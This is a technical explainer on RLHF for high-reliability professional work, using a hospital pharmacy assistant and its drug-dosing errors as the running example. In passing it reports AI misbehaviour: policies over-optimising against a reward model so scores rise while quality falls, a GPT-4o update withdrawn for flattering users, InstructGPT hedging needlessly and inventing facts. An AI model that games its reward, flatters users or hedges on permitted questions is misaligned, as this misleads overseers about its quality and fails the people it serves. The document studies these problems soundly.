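# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for high-reliability professional work: what it asks of raters and their data

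## How human feedback trains a model, and what high reliability means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities they cannot write as a formula, such as whether an explanation is clear or advice is sound. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the first model then learns to produce answers that the second scores highly. OpenAI made the method widely known in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model trained to follow instructions.

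Most work on RLHF concerns general-purpose chat. Hospitals, law firms, banks and engineering offices need a more reliable model, because a single bad answer there can do serious harm. For example, a hospital might want an assistant that answers its pharmacists' questions about doses.

### The training pipeline

The process starts with a language model that has already learned to predict text by training on a very large body of it. The developer first fine-tunes this model on good answers that people have written to sample prompts, training it to imitate them. This step is called supervised fine-tuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, with about 13,000 prompts and about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. Imitation is limited because good answers are expensive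 to write, and for qualities such as tone or caution no single answer is correct. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the method's statistics, adds that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

The next step is therefore to compare answers. The fine-tuned model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater, a person the developer pays to judge answers, picks the better one. Each judgement between two answers is a comparison, and its recorded outcome is a label. Raters can also rank several answers at once. For about 33,000 prompts, Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons each time. Their raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert advises collecting comparisons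 on answers from the model in training or a closely related one, because each model's answers have their own patterns.

The developer then trains a reward model on the labels. Developers usually build it from the language model by replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single number, the score.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The policy, which is the model that will answer users, writes answers to a further set of prompts. No rater reads these answers. The reward model scores them instead, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For InstructGPT, this stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

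### From comparisons to scores

A label is a choice and a score is a number. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the two. It assumes that every answer has an underlying score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a pharmacist asks the assistant for the treatment dose of enoxaparin, a blood thinner, for a patient who weighs 80 kg and has severely impaired kidneys. Answer A recommends 80 mg once a day. Answer B recommends the normal dose, 80 mg every twelve hours. In this patient, the drug would build up at that dose and could cause dangerous bleeding. If the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1.5. Since e^(−1.5) is about 0.22, the predicted chance that a rater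 prefers A is 1 / 1.22, or about 82%. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same prediction. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons can reveal only differences between scores, so a high score does not by itself mean that an answer is good or safe.

To fit the scores, the developer minimises this loss, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the rater chose A, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the rater chose B, it is −log 0.18, or about 1.70. The strength of the push on the score gap equals the probability the reward model gave to the answer the rater rejected, which is 0.18 if the rater chose A and 0.82 if the rater chose B. The surprising label, B, therefore pushes more than four times as hard as the expected one, whether it reflects an insight or a mistake.

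The gap between two scores reflects how consistently raters choose one answer over the other, not how much worse the losing answer is, which is awkward for dangerous work. If 95% of raters prefer a tidy table to a cluttered paragraph, and 95% prefer a safe dose to a dangerous one, the model fits the same gap to both, about 2.9. Some interfaces let raters record how strongly they prefer an answer, but Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook that almost everyone reduces these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Lambert also notes that every answer on offer may be wrong. In that case, a rater who picks the lesser of two overdoses still raises its score.

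### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

A policy that trained on the score alone would move towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. The score would go on rising while the true quality of the answers stalled or fell, which is known as over-optimisation. Developers guard against it by charging the policy for moving away from the model it started as. In place of the bare score, the policy maximises the average of

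r(answer) − β × log(policy's probability of the answer / starting model's probability of it)

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the size of the penalty. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the starting model to give some answer, the logarithm is about 3.0, and with β at 0.1 that answer loses 0.3 points. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers.

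The formula also determines how often the ideal policy still gives a bad answer. This policy takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales the results to sum to one. If the starting model gives each of the two enoxaparin answers half the time, then with the score gap of 1.5 and β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds in favour of the safe dose by e^3, about 20, and the policy still recommends the dangerous dose about once in 21 answers. With β at 0.2, the factor is e^7.5, about 1,800, and the dangerous dose appears less than once in 1,000 answers. Real training only approximates this ideal, but a weak penalty can still make a failure very rare, provided that the reward model scores it below the safe answer. If the reward model reverses the two scores, training with β at 0.2 multiplies the odds in favour of the dangerous dose by the same factor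 of 1,800.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. They turned the formula for the ideal policy around, so that it expresses an answer's score through the policy's own probabilities, and put the result into the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(β log[policy(chosen) / start(chosen)] − β log[policy(rejected) / start(rejected)])

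With direct preference optimization (DPO), the developer can train the policy directly on the comparisons, without reinforcement learning. In experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the longer procedure with reinforcement learning. But DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, and Liu and colleagues conclude that a separate reward model can be the better choice when comparisons are scarce or that assumption fits badly.

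### What high reliability means

OpenAI judged InstructGPT mainly by how often raters preferred its answers. They preferred the largest version to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, Ouyang and colleagues report. A preference rate of this kind is an average over all prompts, and for a general assistant an average is a sensible thing to measure. High reliability is a different kind of standard. It is an upper limit on the rate of harmful failures, where a harmful failure is an answer that could cause serious damage if a professional acted on it:

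P(harmful failure) < ε

The probability runs over the questions that users really ask, and the organisation that has to answer for the consequences fixes ε in advance.

A system can score higher on average than another and still produce more harmful failures. In an invented example, experts score two systems, Fluent and Plain, from 0 to 10 on their answers to the same 10,000 questions, and each harmful failure gets 0. Fluent gets 9 on 9,940 questions and produces harmful failures on the other 60, while Plain gets 8 on 9,995 questions and produces harmful failures on the other 5.

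| | Average score | Harmful failures per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 8.95 | 6 |
| Plain | 8.00 | 0.5 |

Raters comparing the two question by question would prefer Fluent more than 99% of the time. Yet Fluent does harm twelve times as often as Plain, and only Plain meets a limit of 1 in 1,000. Fluent's harmful failures have little effect on its average score, which would rise by about 0.05 if all 60 were replaced with good answers.

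OpenAI ran into a version of this difficulty. Its team first asked raters whether an answer was potentially harmful, but stopped because raters had to speculate too much about how the answer would be used. Several of the more specific failings that raters recorded were too rare to show statistically significant differences between models. Professional work makes it easier to guess how an answer will be used, since a pharmacist who asks for a dose presumably means to use it, but it doesn't make the failings any less rare.

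For the pharmacy assistant, the hospital requires fewer than 1 harmful failure in 1,000 answers. Answer B above counts as a harmful failure, but a correct dose in clumsy wording does not. An assistant that declined every question would meet the limit, so the hospital also requires the assistant to be useful. The limit is not especially strict. If the pharmacists ask 200 questions a day, it permits nearly one harmful failure every five days, so they have good reason to keep checking the answers.

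The developer trains the assistant on 10,000 comparisons, and three pharmacists judge each one, which makes 30,000 judgements. If the fine-tuned model initially produces a harmful failure in 1 answer out of 100, the 20,000 answers in the comparisons include about 200 harmful ones. Only about 2% of the comparisons then contain information about the failures that the hospital most wants to prevent. From the rest, the reward model learns about clarity, completeness and tone.

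### Human feedback beside other training signals in 2026

Developers now combine RLHF with other training signals or replace it with them. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic test of correctness, such as running a program, with no human judgement of the answer. A rubric is a list of separate criteria, often weighted, that an answer meets or fails. An AI judge is a language model that compares or grades answers in place of a rater. When developers use a rubric, an AI judge usually applies it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how rubrics extend training to open-ended tasks but make it depend heavily on the quality of the judge.

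When a program can check the answer, developers often train without preference data. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, rates preference tuning as good for taste and poor for correctness. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says the language model's developers chose verifiable rewards over RLHF because a program could check the answer to every prompt in their data. This let them avoid training a reward model, whose noise might overwhelm the training signal.

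Developers differ considerably in how they train models on answers that no program can check. The Chinese developer DeepSeek stopped using a conventional reward model. In the training that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes, the model being trained also judges answers against rubrics, and the company needed only a small, varied set of human annotations. The chip maker NVIDIA kept human preferences and combined them with other training signals. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA sent each prompt to whichever program or reward model suited it. The company also trained a specialist chat model, mainly by RLHF and partly on newly collected preferences. The final model learned to copy this specialist on 20% of the prompts in one round of training and 30% in the next.

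NVIDIA also no longer uses a plain Bradley-Terry reward model. It uses a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before it gives scores. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which such models handled unfamiliar answers better, but NVIDIA still used human comparisons to train its own. Smaller teams can use a reward model that others have published, as the developers of Rufus-Air, an open training recipe, did. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports that the model could not reliably determine whether an answer met complex constraints, a limit that matters for professional questions, so the developers left out prompts with such constraints.

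Some human effort has moved from judging answers to building tasks. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports that training on software tasks from experts at the data company Surge AI raised the model's score on a coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro V2, from 86.9% to 92.1%. People are still paid to compare answers. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists preference selection among the jobs that workers on data platforms do to improve the company's models. Lambert writes that nobody outside the leading companies knows how their latest models balance human against AI preferences, and as of 2026 no open model has come with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it.

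## Deciding whether preference feedback suits the work

Comparisons by qualified professionals are expensive, so a developer that could use another training signal needs a good reason to pay for them. The usual case rests on four premises: experts can recognise a good answer more easily than they can specify or write one; comparisons give the model feedback on its own mistakes; raters can reward answers that express doubt; and a professional's sense of which error is worse can shape the training signal. All four hold in part, but better for qualities such as emphasis and tone than for the dangerous errors that a hospital most wants to prevent.

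### Recognising a good answer

A senior pharmacist can often see at once that an answer buries the important point, or explains too much for a colleague in a hurry, even if they cannot state a general rule. OpenAI relied on this kind of judgement for InstructGPT. According to its announcement of the model, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the company used human feedback because the problems it wanted to solve were complex and subjective, and simple automatic metrics did not fully capture them.

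Raters can judge whether an answer is clear by reading it, but checking a fact requires knowledge from outside the answer. To tell whether 80 mg of enoxaparin once a day is right for a patient with severely impaired kidneys, a pharmacist has to remember the dose or look it up, and could then write it down. The written dose is more useful to the developer than a preference label, because a program can check every later answer to that question against it. A pharmacist who doesn't look up the dose may choose the wrong one because the text around it reads better.

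A comparison also can't record that both answers are unacceptable. The developer can let raters reject both, but the usual training method can't use that verdict. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave raters the option "Neither response is valid" when building *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public NVIDIA set of more than 40,000 comparisons, and removed every item for which even one rater chose it. That makes sense for a general-purpose data set, but in a pharmacy the removed items would be the questions on which the model fails completely, and an expert should write the correct answers to them.

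Another remedy is to add a third answer that declines to give a dose and refers the pharmacist to a kidney specialist. If raters prefer it to both of the others, the labels show that neither was good enough to use. The assistant should then not give any answer that scores lower than declining.

### Learning from the model's own mistakes

Supervised fine-tuning never marks the model's own answers as bad. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, gives two reasons why this matters. The first, from learning theory, is that a teacher who only provides examples can mislead a learner by leaving some out, but a learner who can propose answers and be told they are wrong will eventually discover the mistake.

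The second argument, which Goldberg credits to John Schulman of OpenAI, concerns questions that a model has to answer from its own knowledge. If the model has already learned a fact, training it on an example answer strengthens the right connection. If it hasn't, the training may make it memorise that one answer, or may teach it a more general habit of giving specific answers it doesn't know. The developer can't limit the examples to facts the model knows, because nobody has a list of them. Feedback on the model's own answers discourages the habit, since invented answers are usually wrong and get low scores.

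InstructGPT provides an early test. As history, its headline results were impressive. Raters still preferred the largest version in 71% of comparisons when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples, down from 85% without them. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues report. But the argument about mistakes calls for a different comparison, between InstructGPT and the model that had learned only by imitation. OpenAI published these figures with its announcement:

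| | GPT-3 | Imitation only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (higher is better) | 22% | 21% | 41% |
| Answers with invented facts (lower is better) | 41% | 8% | 17% |

The paper puts InstructGPT's rate of invented facts at 21% instead of 17%, but the models rank in the same order. A reader of Goldberg's post cited this result as evidence against the argument, because the model invented facts less often before learning from preferences than after. Another reader replied that the difference appeared only in the largest model.

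However, the two rows measure different kinds of task. OpenAI counted invented facts on tasks such as summarising, where the prompt contained everything the model needed. Goldberg's argument is about answering from memory, which is closer to what TruthfulQA tests. On TruthfulQA, imitation brought no gain, while RLHF nearly doubled the score. The raters' instructions may also have affected the results, because raters put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. A hospital would want raters to apply the same priorities in both.

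The case for using preference feedback on the pharmacy assistant therefore depends largely on where it gets its doses. If it answers from memory, the argument for showing it its own mistakes is fairly strong. If it answers from passages it looks up in the hospital's dosing guide, the 2022 figures give no reason to expect preference feedback to make it invent less, and the developer can check its answers against the passages instead. The developer also shouldn't expect preference feedback to teach the model pharmacology it lacks. OpenAI used less than 2% as much computing and data for this training as for the original model, and described it as bringing out abilities the model already had.

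### Rewarding an answer that declines

Raters can reward an assistant for expressing doubt, declining or referring the user to a colleague. InstructGPT shows that such training can work. When prompted to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, it tended to give true but uninformative answers, whereas GPT-3 more often made confident false statements.

Preference training can also make a model hedge too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspect they caused this by instructing raters to reward humility. Without such an instruction, training may well produce the opposite bias. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models learn this preference.

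The developer therefore has to decide how much caution it wants, and a fixed set of payoffs makes the decision explicit. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 9. If the assistant's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9 = 10p − 9

This is above 0, the score for declining, only when p is above 0.9.

| Chance of being right | Expected score if a wrong answer gets 0 | Expected score if a wrong answer gets −9 |
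|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −4.0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | −1.0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.5 |

In the middle column, answering beats declining, however slim the chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a main reason why models still make things up after training. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%.

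They propose this for tests, but the same scoring can serve as a training reward, and Goldberg suggests a similar scheme. Goldberg points out that a model that never says "I don't know" can't be rewarded for saying it, so the developer may first need to teach it by example. Goldberg adds that the model may then learn to say it too often.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors as equally serious. They write that the penalty would ideally reflect the likely harm, but that this is impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. That objection is fair for a public benchmark, but a hospital has one application and one group of users, so it can set different penalties for different kinds of question. If a wrong answer loses L points, answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above L / (1 + L). L might be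 1 for a question about storing tablets, which gives a threshold of 50%, and 99 for a question about the dose of a blood thinner, which gives a threshold of 99%.

A threshold of 90% may be too low for the hospital's limit of 1 harmful failure in 1,000 answers. An assistant that answered 1,000 questions, each with a 90% chance of being right, would get about 100 wrong. It would meet the limit only if fewer than 1 in 100 of those wrong answers were harmful. The thresholds also work only if the assistant's confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking this by comparing its accuracy and error rates at several thresholds.

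Ordinary comparisons convey such payoffs poorly, because the gap between two scores reflects only how consistently raters choose one response over the other. To put declining 9 points above a wrong answer, raters would have to choose the wrong answer only about once in 8,100 comparisons. If, more realistically, they prefer a right answer to declining and declining to a wrong answer 95% of the time each, both gaps are about 2.9 points. Compared with declining, a wrong answer then loses as many points as a right one gains, so the assistant scores higher on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% confident, however dangerous the raters think a wrong dose is. If the hospital wants a threshold of 90% or 99%, the developer has to set the penalty directly.

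### Conveying which error is worse

Preference feedback can rank errors by severity, as the fourth premise says. A pharmacist who compares an answer that leaves out a needed blood test with one that gives ten times the correct dose will choose the first, and nobody has to write a rule for this. That helps with errors the developer did not foresee. As with declining, though, the label records only which answer was preferred, not by how much, and the reward model then combines everything it has learned into a single score.

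When a single reward score covers both style and safety, polish can make up for a safety fault. Suppose the reward model has learned to add 2 points for a clear layout and 1.5 points for a warning about bleeding. A tidy answer without the warning then beats a plain answer with it by half a point, and reinforcement learning will favour the tidy one. The developer can prevent this by training a separate safety score and giving credit for layout only to answers that pass it. Raters then have to judge safety separately from style, which takes longer.

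Rare failures are a further problem because the policy's objective, as Liu and colleagues write it, is an average over prompts. A kind of question that seldom comes up therefore has little influence, however dangerous a wrong answer would be. InstructGPT had trouble with questions that rest on a false assumption. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that few of their training prompts contained false assumptions. In more dangerous work, a pharmacist might mistakenly ask for the usual daily dose of methotrexate for arthritis. Arthritis patients take this drug once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. If the comparisons include no such question, nothing in them discourages the assistant from accepting the false assumption.

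This objection applies to any signal that the developer averages over prompts, including rubrics and automatic tests. The remedy is to choose the prompts deliberately. Ouyang and colleagues recommend having people search for prompts that make the model fail, and a hospital could start with its own records of medication errors. Preferences differ from these other signals because approval can rise while quality falls. Lambert recounts in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update after three days in April 2025 because it flattered users, although the training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics.

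### What a medical trial of rubrics found

If experts can describe the errors they fear, the developer can write them into a rubric and weight each one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in medicine in *InfiMed-ORBIT*. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and tested it on HealthBench-Hard, the 1,000 hardest cases in a set of medical conversations that OpenAI published with expert-designed rubrics.

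Their method, ORBIT, starts from about 2,000 medical consultations. For each one, a program finds similar cases among the HealthBench rubrics, leaving out those in the hard set. A language model uses them as examples to write roughly 12 new criteria for the consultation, each worth between −10 and +10 points. The lowest values, −8 to −10, are for errors that could threaten life, such as recommending the wrong medicine. The model in training then writes eight answers. An AI judge decides which criteria each answer meets, and the reward is the sum of their points. Training raises the probability of the answers that score above the average of the eight. The researchers later repeated the process with about 8,000 and 28,000 consultations.

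| HealthBench-Hard score | Before training | 2,000 consultations | 28,000 consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 7.0 | 27.5 | 37.3 |
| Emergency referrals | 9.3 | 39.9 | 51.6 |
| Hedging | 12.2 | 32.2 | 43.8 |
| Completeness | 0.8 | 38.1 | 48.9 |
| Accuracy | 24.1 | 31.8 | 38.1 |
| Communication quality | 57.5 | 45.3 | 42.1 |

The scores for referral and hedging rose sharply, so a model can learn caution without comparisons. In one case, a woman described severe daily mood swings a month after giving birth. The original model reassured her. The trained model also advised her to contact emergency services if she had thoughts of harming herself or others, and to see the doctor who had prescribed her medication.

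Communication quality fell. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the many criteria that penalise unsafe answers, which led the model to write longer, more defensive ones. They consider the trade-off worthwhile because missing a warning sign is more dangerous than being wordy. A hospital that disagreed could change the weights. This is an advantage over a reward model trained on comparisons, where the balance between safety and style is hidden in a single score.

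The overall gain calls for caution because completeness improved far more than accuracy, and a model can meet more criteria simply by writing more. In one training run, the average answer grew from about 560 tokens, or word fragments, to nearly 2,300. The training criteria also came from the same family of rubrics as the test, and Wang and colleagues accept that their result shows success on new cases within that shared framework, not with entirely new kinds of criteria. A HealthBench score is an average, so even a high one would not establish that harmful failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000.

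It is also unclear how much better rubrics are than imitation. On 200 of the test cases, ORBIT raised the score by 11.1 points, while fine-tuning on answers from Baichuan-M2, a larger medical model, raised it by 6.3. The difference of about 4.7 points has a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to 10.5, so it could be due to chance. Combining the methods looks promising. In another experiment, ORBIT reached 25.2 when it started from a lightly fine-tuned model and 20.2 when it did not. The trial had no model trained on preferences, so it can't show that rubrics work better than comparisons.

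Wang and colleagues also tested five small medical models trained mainly on questions with set answers or on reasoning problems. All five scored 0. This could reflect a limit of verifiable rewards, since a program can easily mark an exam answer but not a consultation. Or the models may simply have started from a weak base, since Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model of similar size, also scored 0.

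The trained model scored 17.9 when the language model saw the expert rubrics before writing criteria, and 10.7 in an otherwise similar run without them. A few thousand cases with well-written criteria can therefore guide training on many more, so an expert's hour is more useful spent writing criteria than judging single comparisons.

### Matching the signal to the task

Most professional answers call for more than one signal. In a legal memo, a program can check that every cited case exists, a lawyer can list the points the memo must cover, and only a lawyer's judgement can settle whether the advice is too timid. In a financial report, a program can recompute the figures and an accountant can list the required disclosures, but how prominently to present a risk is a matter of judgement. It makes sense to use the most checkable signal available for each part, and to compare only answers that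 have already passed the tests and met the most serious criteria, so that a pleasant style can't make up for a serious error.

Some questions leave out a fact that the answer depends on. If a pharmacist asks for a dose of enoxaparin without mentioning the patient's kidney function, a rater who sees only the question and the answer can't know which dose is safe. The developer should reward the assistant for asking about kidney function.

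| Situation | Signal that fits | In the pharmacy assistant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program can test the answer | Verifiable reward, with a penalty for wrong answers and no penalty for declining | Comparing the dose with the hospital's dosing guide | The test covers only part of the answer |
| Experts can write down what a good answer must contain or avoid | Rubric, with large negative weights for dangerous errors | Warning about bleeding; never accepting a daily dose of methotrexate for arthritis | Answers grow longer to meet more criteria, and nobody penalises errors missing from the list |
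| Experts can judge an answer but can't state the rule | Comparisons by qualified raters, among answers that have passed the checks above | Putting the most urgent point first; giving the right amount of detail | Raters may reward confidence or polish |
| The question lacks a fact that the answer depends on | Fixed payoffs that favour asking or declining over guessing | Asking about kidney function before giving a dose | The assistant may ask or decline too often |

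## How accurate the ratings must be

A developer that uses comparisons for part of the pharmacy assistant's training has to decide how many wrong labels it can accept. Pharmacists get tired, misread a unit or click the wrong button. These mistakes are random errors if they are independent of one another and equally likely in either direction. Random errors don't change the ranking of answers, but they make each label weaker evidence and shrink large differences in score more than small ones. Extra labels cannot correct shared errors, which most raters make in the same direction.

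### What random error does

Let p be the probability that a rater who never slips prefers answer A to answer B, and let e be the chance that a slip reverses the label. The label favours A if the rater prefers A and doesn't slip, or prefers B and does:

P(label favours A) = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If 90% of careful raters would prefer A and slips reverse 20% of labels, 74% of the labels favour A. Most labels would still favour A at any error rate below 50%, but here the majority's lead over an even split falls from 40 percentage points to 24. In general, an error rate of e multiplies the lead by 1 − 2e.

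Random variation in an average of n labels falls only with the square root of n, so the developer needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels to see the smaller lead equally clearly. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves a matching result for a version of DPO that allows for a known error rate. Its bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one grows as 1 / (1 − 2e) and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. The assistant's 10,000 comparisons are about as useful as 3,600 error-free ones at 20% error, and about as useful as 400 at 40%.

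Random error also limits the score gap that the reward model can learn. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that a label favours the better one. If random error flips a share e of the labels, the better answer wins at most 1 − e of them, however bad the other answer is, so the gap cannot exceed log((1 − e) / e).

| Error rate | Labels needed, compared with no error | Largest learnable gap | A true gap of 5 becomes | A true gap of 2 becomes |
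|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | No limit | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 2.20 | 2.14 | 1.42 |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 1.39 | 1.36 | 0.99 |
| 30% | 6.3 times | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 40% | 25 times | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

Suppose an overdose should lower an answer's score by 5 points and a missing storage instruction should lower it by 2. At 20% error, the reward model learns deductions of 1.36 and 0.99, so the dangerous fault looks only slightly worse than the minor one. If the model learns each fault separately and adds up the deductions, an answer with the right dose and two minor omissions loses 1.98 points, while a complete answer with an overdose loses only 1.36. A smaller β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, would make the policy respond more strongly to every gap but would not restore the proportions between them.

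The same formulas give a rough estimate of how accurate the ratings must be to meet the hospital's limit. To cut harmful failures from 1 answer in 100 to 1 in 1,000, training has to multiply the odds against them by about 10. For the ideal policy, that requires a score gap of 2.3β. With β at 0.5, the gap is 1.16, which the reward model can learn only if the error rate is below about 24%. With β at 0.2, the gap is 0.46 and the error rate can be as high as 39%. These figures look lenient because they assume purely random error, plenty of comparisons for every kind of dangerous answer, and no other quality that could make up for the danger. A lower β also weakens the penalty, which leaves more room for over-optimisation.

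### Estimating the error rate from agreement

The developer rarely knows e, but it can see how often raters agree. Two raters who err independently at the same rate agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Solving for the error rate e gives e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2. If two pharmacists agree on 71% of comparisons, the square root is about 0.65, so each pharmacist is wrong about 18% of the time. The 73% agreement among OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT would imply an error rate of about 16%.

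This calculation assumes that all comparisons are equally hard and each has one right answer, and that the raters are equally accurate and err independently. Different assumptions can change the result considerably. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) describes raters with different error rates, who disagree exactly when one of them errs. If one of the two pharmacists were always right, 71% agreement would mean the other erred 29% of the time.

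Comparisons also differ in difficulty. *CleanRM* (2026) contrasts answers that break an explicit instruction, where the preference is clear, with answers that trade practical help against empathy, where raters can reasonably differ. Two raters who knew the right answer to the same 42% of comparisons and guessed on the rest would also agree 71% of the time, but each would be wrong 29% of the time. For equally accurate raters who err independently, 18% is therefore the lowest error rate consistent with 71% agreement. If raters share mistakes, the true rate can be higher, and correcting agreement for chance, as kappa does, cannot reveal those shared mistakes.

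Estimates of the error rate in HH-RLHF, a public set of about 160,000 comparisons from Anthropic, range from 10% to 39%. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its raters about 63% of the time. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) infers from this an error rate of 10–15%, although the formula above gives about 25%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39%. At 10% error the developer would need 1.6 times as many labels as with perfect raters, and at 39% about 21 times as many.

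### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons that they held back from training. If some of those labels are wrong, even a perfect model cannot match them all. A model matches a label when both are right or both are wrong. Suppose a share e of the labels are wrong, and the model is right on a share a of the comparisons. If the model's errors are independent of the label errors, its measured accuracy is e + (1 − 2e)a. If 18% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 82% and a model that is right 90% of the time scores about 76%.

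A score well above the ceiling suggests that the model has learned the raters' mistakes. *TamilEOT* (2026), which concerns software that detects when a telephone caller has finished speaking, applies this reasoning to its own test set. A check put the accuracy of the labels at 97.1%, so a model that scored much higher would be agreeing with the labellers' errors. The best model scored 86%, and label quality was not what limited it. The check itself relied on one listener's judgments of 197 clips, and three of those judgments turned out to be wrong.

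The ceiling can be much lower in professional work. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had two groups of five professional designers rank AI-generated designs. They put the ceiling for a single designer at 74.1%. A small model trained on the rankings reached 61.1%, nearly half the distance from guessing to the ceiling, and none of the nine existing systems they tried exceeded 55%. Some of the designers' disagreement may be legitimate difference in taste, but that explanation is harder to accept when pharmacists disagree about a dose.

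The ceiling makes ordinary comparisons a poor safety test for the hospital. If 18% of the test labels are wrong, a reward model that errs on 1% of comparisons scores 81.4%, and one that errs on 0.1% scores 81.9%. A tenfold difference in error rate changes the score by about half a percentage point.

### Rare failures

The assistant's first batch of 20,000 answers includes about 200 harmful ones. If training lowers that rate to the hospital's limit of 1 in 1,000, a second batch of the same size from the improved model would include only about 20.

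Three pharmacists judge each comparison, so those 20 answers would receive about 60 judgements. At an error rate of 18%, about 11 of the 60 would favour the dangerous answer. The 20 answers would also involve different drugs and different mistakes, so the reward model might have only one or two examples of each kind of mistake to learn from. A mistake that occurs once in 10,000 answers has a 14% chance of not appearing in the batch. To find 200 harmful answers by chance, the developer would need 100,000 comparisons, ten times its budget.

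The developer therefore has to look for harmful answers deliberately. For example, it could have the assistant write 50 answers to each of 100 risky questions. If 1 in 25 answers is harmful, the 5,000 answers will include about 200 harmful ones. A program can pick out doses that differ from the hospital's guide, and pharmacists can confirm the errors and compare each dangerous answer with a safe one. The set should include questions for which an unusually high dose is correct, or the reward model may learn to penalise any high number. Because the developer chose the questions for their risk, it cannot use the failure rate on them to estimate the rate in daily use.

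### What happened when researchers reversed labels

Researchers have tested the effect of random error by reversing labels on purpose. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), an early study, treated a large reward model's labels as correct and reversed a chosen share of them. It then used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model on the altered labels and measured how often the trained model beat its starting version at summarising posts and continuing conversations.

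Each extra 10 percentage points of label error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when error was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The trained model still won more than half the time at 45% error, but less than half at 50%, where the labels hold no information. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model did not generally help.

The label formula explains this pattern. The information in each label is proportional to (1 − 2e)², which falls to 16% of its full value at 30% error, 4% at 40% and 1% at 45%. A large data set can make up for the first loss much more easily than the other two.

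Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. They trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public data sets. With 30% of the labels reversed, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. This measure understates the damage, because guessing gets half the comparisons right. A model that started at 70% accuracy and kept 79% of it would score about 55%, losing about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. Shen and colleagues also found that the models became less confident as label errors increased, with predicted probabilities moving towards 50%, as the cap on score gaps implies.

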